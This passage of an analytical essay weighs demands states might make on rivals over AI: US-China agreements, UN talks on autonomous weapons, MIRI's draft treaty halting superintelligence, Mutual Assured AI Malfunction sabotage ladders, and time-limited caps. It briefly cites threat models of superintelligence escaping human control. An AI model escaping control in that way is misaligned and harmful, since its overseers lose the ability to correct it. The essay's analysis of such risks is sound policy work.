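| Discuss AI risks and report incidents (both, September 2026) | Yes, with the details unsettled | Some secrecy and embarrassment |
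| Keep humans involved in military AI decisions (both, November 2026) | Yes, according to Bessent | Little or a lot, depending on the version |

This record fits the view that small requests succeed more often, but it would look much the same if governments had only agreed to things they already wanted to do. The nuclear promise didn't require either country to give up a system it was known to be planning. The only request that clearly called for a large concession came from China and concerned chips, so it differed from the others in more than size.

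The failure in Geneva shows that a request can fail even when it is easy to grant. In 2024 the United States asked China to talk about dangerous AI and got nowhere, but China agreed to nearly the same request in 2026. By then, Mythos had alarmed both governments and AI agents had broken into real websites, so the risks probably seemed less theoretical. China's position in the wider relationship had also changed, with regular summits and a truce on trade.

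A moderate request would be more informative. Washington might ask Beijing to give notice before any training run above an agreed size, and offer the same in return. Both sides would disclose valuable information without stopping any work. If China accepted, that would be evidence that the dialogue could produce agreements that require both sides to give up something significant. But Chris McGuire, a former official on the American National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

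None of these requests came with a threat of force, so we can't tell from them whether a small AI demand would be safer than a large one in a crisis. At most, they show that two rivals can discuss AI while one is restricting the other's access to chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw some value in the September summit's working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel has not yet been publicly tested in a dispute.

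### Autonomous weapons and the need for consensus

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states make decisions by consensus.

A full ban would outlaw every autonomous weapon, while the main alternative would ban some and set rules for the rest. A navy might have to give up automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship under a full ban, because a sailor may not have time to approve each shot. It could keep them under the alternative if it used them only in certain places or against certain objects.

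Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* lists 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020. China was among them, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, which would have left it free to develop them. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama were also on the list, and by 2026 they had joined Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing talks on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

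The best-known campaigners also accept a mixture of bans and rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a similar position. This is a smaller demand than a full ban but would be harder to verify. A drone allowed to attack only radar stations could look exactly like one that attacks people, and a software update might turn one into the other.

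The main dispute in 2026 was whether any new rules should be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text by leaving its legal status open. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the procedure. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. The negotiators gave the experts two more years to write an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

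The result was weaker than most governments wanted. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states had supported a resolution that called for negotiations in a vote by a UN General Assembly committee. The General Assembly decides by vote, but in Geneva a single government can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore had to reduce their demand until the most reluctant state would accept it, much as the coercer in Sechser's model makes the safe demand if it can't risk a refusal.

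American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules in the same week that Bessent announced the agreement with China on human involvement. Washington may see an unwritten understanding with one rival as more flexible than a treaty with 127 other members. The contrast also suggests that governments are more willing to accept a principle of human control than a legal duty that outsiders could use to judge their weapons.

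Requiring consensus keeps the large arms producers in the talks, but it also lets them delay the result while their armed forces buy more autonomous weapons. Some observers and former military officials think supporters of a treaty on these weapons should be ready to start a separate process. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and they might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

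## Proposals to halt or limit advanced AI worldwide

Researchers have proposed far broader limits on AI than any government is known to have asked a rival to accept. One group wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Another wants states to threaten to sabotage any project that could give one country sole control of superintelligence. Nobody has tried to enforce such limits, so the arguments for them depend more on judgement than the lessons drawn from past crises do. But the proposals show what a demand for broad limits on AI might include, and what could happen to a state that refused it.

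### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, with commentary, to halt advanced AI development. They think developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could lead to human extinction.

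The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

| Amount of training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Companies passed this ceiling some time ago. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the American model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The demand is compellent by Sechser's test because developers would have to stop something they already do, though they could keep running their existing models.

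Governments would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² FLOP but four years to perform 10²⁴, so a large secret run on a permitted cluster would be very slow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives governments 120 days to move their clusters. This period begins only when the treaty takes effect, so a government still deciding whether to sign is under no pressure from the deadline.

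Like any fixed cap, the limit on chips would soon become too loose if training methods kept improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. They therefore also want to ban research that advances general AI capabilities, although they dislike restricting research.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. A challenge inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. In the website version, the council would have 15 member states, and a majority could approve an inspection. The two-member council would probably be easier for Washington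 and Beijing to accept, but would give each less assurance about the other.

In return for stopping, members would get evidence that their rivals had stopped too and could keep using AI chips under supervision. States outside the agreement would get no AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

A state that refused to join, or that joined and cheated, would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. If there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The council would review each action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or regard it as aggression, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its own data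 centres.

The draft includes assurances. A member that used force would have to publish its conditions for stopping, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. This is much clearer than what Saddam Hussein heard in 2003. But the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country could come under suspicion because one of its companies trained a medical model slightly above them, although any response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

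Leaving the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder than joining it. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it left, and other states could still attack it afterwards if it resumed the banned work. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because a government couldn't join on a trial basis, joining is a larger demand than the limits on training alone suggest.

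The draft doesn't explain how to force the United States or China to join. Scher and colleagues expect both countries' leaders to agree once they understand the danger, and then to bring in almost every other country. The threat of force would therefore be directed mainly at third countries, and would be most dangerous if one of them was a nuclear power such as Russia.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

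Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that an agreement could hold without a threat of force. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, and call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They regard it as the default, since states already spy on one another and large data centres are hard to protect. Their ladder of responses has five rungs:

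1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** The attacker strikes the data centre itself.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, though, the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison isn't encouraging, since Iran and the United States were still in conflict over that programme in November 2026, after two rounds of bombing.

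Whether MAIM deters or compels depends on when the threat is made. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of a forbidden activity is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. For a state that hasn't begun, the threat is deterrent. But developers may automate their research gradually, and a rival may find out only when most of the work is already automated, by which point the threat would be compellent.

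Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They object that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it obeys or refuses and the sabotage works. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the state and sabotage has an 80% chance of destroying it. Continuing is then worth 20 on average, while stopping leaves the state with nothing. A threat to destroy only the project therefore gives the state no reason to stop.

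The threatening state could promise to do more damage, which would mean escalating further, or it could demand less. If the rival could keep a slower, human-led programme worth 50, it would do better to give up intelligence recursion than to risk sabotage for an average payoff of 20. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly reply that they hope the threat would push states towards safer methods even if it didn't stop them from pursuing superintelligence. They add that a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. Both points suggest that MAIM would be better at enforcing a narrow limit than a complete halt.

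### The argument for threatening force

Scher and colleagues would use force to protect an agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues to protect a balance of power. In both cases, threatening a rival makes sense only if four things are true:

1. The danger is extreme enough to justify some risk of war.
2. Other states can see a violation in time.
3. The target believes the threat.
4. The target would rather comply than fight.

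Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no government should accept such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are good evidence that many researchers are worried, but much weaker evidence of the true risk, because nobody has built superintelligence before. Even if the risk is 10%, a threat of force is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk enough to outweigh the added danger of war.

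Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on domination, since a state with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals. James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He thinks AI won't make it safe to attack a nuclear power, because the attacker couldn't rehearse a disarming strike, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a state that fell behind would have less reason to bomb its rival's data centres. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of domination could still cause an attack.

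Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that either side could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Their claim is a forecast, and several companies are planning on something like it. Fearon's objection is stronger because it would apply even to a large lead, but it doesn't address the danger that nobody could control the winning system.

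Detecting a violation in time would be difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead, and sabotage what is only a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough that needed few chips. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms. If each side expects the other to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough, both have a reason to attack early.

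Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections and regular talks to reduce confusion. They also say most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Their point about the race is fair, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to ignore a warning that might be false. The inspectors proposed by Scher and colleagues would provide better information, but only after the suspected country had agreed to let them in.

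Rivals might not believe the threat. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy and prepare cyberattacks, which makes the lower rungs of the ladder believable. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, so this example shows only that vague threats don't always fail.

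Threats higher on the escalation ladder are less believable and more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, a state could enforce its demand only by threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival might see as an escalation. But companies also have to keep out criminals and terrorists, and the same defences would keep out a foreign government.

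The target also has to prefer compliance to war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia wouldn't believe an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If so, it would also have little reason to believe an American promise not to take advantage of a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead rely on mutual vulnerability, with each side able to sabotage the other if it cheated. This might work between the United States and China, but it would help a country with a weak AI programme much less. They accept that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

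Scher and colleagues argue that a halt isn't really a loss, because superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as everyone else. A government that accepted this would need little persuasion to stop, but one that rejected it would see a halt as giving up its economy and defence for no good reason, and might prefer to fight. Threats would be most useful against governments between these two positions. Some of these governments might be willing to stop if they knew everyone else had, and for them inspections could matter more than the threat of military force.

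### Reassuring rivals without asking them to stop

A state that is ahead in AI could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests ways for the United States to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. The paper presents this mainly as a benefit to the United States, because it would make a preventive attack on the US AI programme less likely.

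One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise, for example by making it in public, so that the government risks its reputation if it breaks it (an "audience cost"). Patell and Guest think this is much harder with superintelligence than in ordinary diplomacy. Suppose a government would lose 50 in reputation by breaking the promise but gain 1,000 by dominating the world. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had superintelligence, and then break it. The people in charge might also change, or become more ambitious as their power grew.

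A stronger method is to make domination difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their ideas include hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, but they describe the more ambitious mechanisms as speculative, partly because some of the technology doesn't exist. They also suggest more ordinary measures, such as changing the government's rules on using AI and on going to war.

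Restraint becomes more practical if the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI could let any country dominate the world, a 50% chance that the United States would get such a system first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against China. Together, these imply a 10% chance that the United States would use such a system against China. If Chinese leaders would attack American data centres only when that chance was above 8%, Washington could avoid an attack by persuading them to lower their 40% estimate to 30%, which would reduce the overall chance to 7.5%. It wouldn't have to convince them that it was harmless.

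These figures are invented, and nobody knows where a real government's threshold would be. There is better evidence that a record of restraint can make promises more believable, and Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Cebul and colleagues. Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust of a country with superintelligence as more or less fixed, which may be too pessimistic. But even a promise that everyone believed would address only the fear of domination, and wouldn't help if the system escaped American control.

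A state could also pair a demand with reassurance. If the United States wanted China to accept a cap on training, it could first limit what its own armed forces may do with their most advanced models. A company could easily announce that it had written such a pledge into its models' instructions, but China would want a way to check that the military's version contained it too.

### Limits with an end date

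How long a limit lasts affects how much a state gives up by accepting it. The MIRI draft has no fixed end, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it after researchers have a long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They leave the exact conditions open, so a government would have to sign without knowing when the halt would end.

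*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None of them contains specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a state can leave before then.

Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a cap on training:

| Condition | Advantage | Drawback |
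| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived | The danger may not have passed, and companies can prepare to race |
| Approval by a council of experts | The decision can follow the science | Governments may disagree with the council |
| No condition | The cap stays while the danger lasts | It may also stay after the danger has gone |

He recommends halting development for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out when development could safely continue, and its conditions would apply once the period ended. This would postpone the hardest argument without leaving the halt entirely open-ended. A government worried about permanent inferiority might accept five years more readily than "until it is safe", though it could still fear that the organisation would set conditions it could not meet.

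Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. States that left could rejoin the AI race, whereas the MIRI draft would make them disable their chips first. Finke's version is a smaller demand, but it gives each member less protection against the others changing their minds.

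### Steps that stop less

Some proposals would let most AI development continue. Barnett recommends that governments protect their ability to restrain AI later, even if they don't want to restrain it now. For example, they could track new AI chips as they leave the factory, while only a few factories make them. This would require governments to give up much less than a halt would, and a rival could accept it without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous.

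Barnett also describes how the prospect of a ban could make it harder to enforce. Governments that expected a ban might buy extra chips and hide them so that they could continue developing AI after everyone else had stopped. A sweeping demand might therefore cause some of the concealment it was meant to prevent, especially if negotiations dragged on. If governments were tracking new chips before anyone proposed a halt, they would have less opportunity to hide them.

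In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. Members would make military AI recognisable, perhaps with special hardware or digital watermarks. This would ease the verification problem that puts AI in their "dead zone", but it would do little about a civilian model that became uncontrollable.

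In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (July) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) called for AI development to be paced. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the second. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

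A company can admit evaluators without asking a rival government for anything, so this step carries almost no risk of escalation. It might help the United States build a record of restraint, but it wouldn't reassure Beijing much unless Chinese officials trusted the evaluators or could see their findings. Global cooperation would eventually require governments to decide how much to slow down and for how long, and the larger proposals disagree on both questions.

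The proposals look quite different when we read them as demands:

| Proposal | What must stop | Time limit | What compliance buys | What may follow refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 120 days to move chips, in the website version | Evidence that others have stopped, and supervised use of chips | Sanctions, then force |
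| MAIM | Bids for AI dominance | None | No sabotage | Sabotage, then strikes |
| Finke's temporary cap | Training above an agreed size | The cap lasts for a fixed period | The same limits on others, and a date for review | Sanctions or a damaged reputation |
| American restraint | Nothing by the rival | None | Not applicable | Nothing |

### The risk of asking for too little

A modest demand is less likely to cause a crisis, but it may not end the AI race. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that avoids a dispute over AI limits now could face a more dangerous one later.

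Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close their rivals are. Her argument depends heavily on openness, which competition tends to discourage, and it does little to address Brundage's worry about accidents.

A rough calculation shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose a modest agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe from the race by a quarter, and a rival would accept it 80% of the time. An agreed halt would reduce the risk to 5%, but a refused demand for one would add five percentage points because of the crisis that followed. All these figures are invented:

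| Choice | Risk if the race alone has a 20% chance of catastrophe | Risk if it has a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make no demand | 20% | 60% |
| Make the modest demand | 16% | 48% |
| Demand a halt, with a 20% chance of acceptance | 21% | 53% |
| Demand a halt, with a 50% chance of acceptance | 15% | 35% |

Demanding a halt is the better choice only when the chance of acceptance is above 45% if the race is fairly safe, or above 28% if it is very dangerous. People who disagree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about which demand to make, even if they agree about how rivals bargain. There is some evidence on how rivals respond to large demands, but the danger of the race is mostly a matter of judgement.

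Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. If they are right, that favours starting with a modest demand, provided this doesn't take so long that a halt is no longer possible. They describe a staged path in which the two countries would begin with a joint declaration and build up to the full agreement. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

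Sechser's model helps to explain a weakness of the staged path. A target resists a small demand more strongly if it expects a larger one to follow, and here the larger demand has already been published. China might refuse to declare its data centres because a later stage would close some of them. Washington could make the early steps easier to accept by giving each one an end date, offering something in return, and letting either side stop after those steps without punishment.
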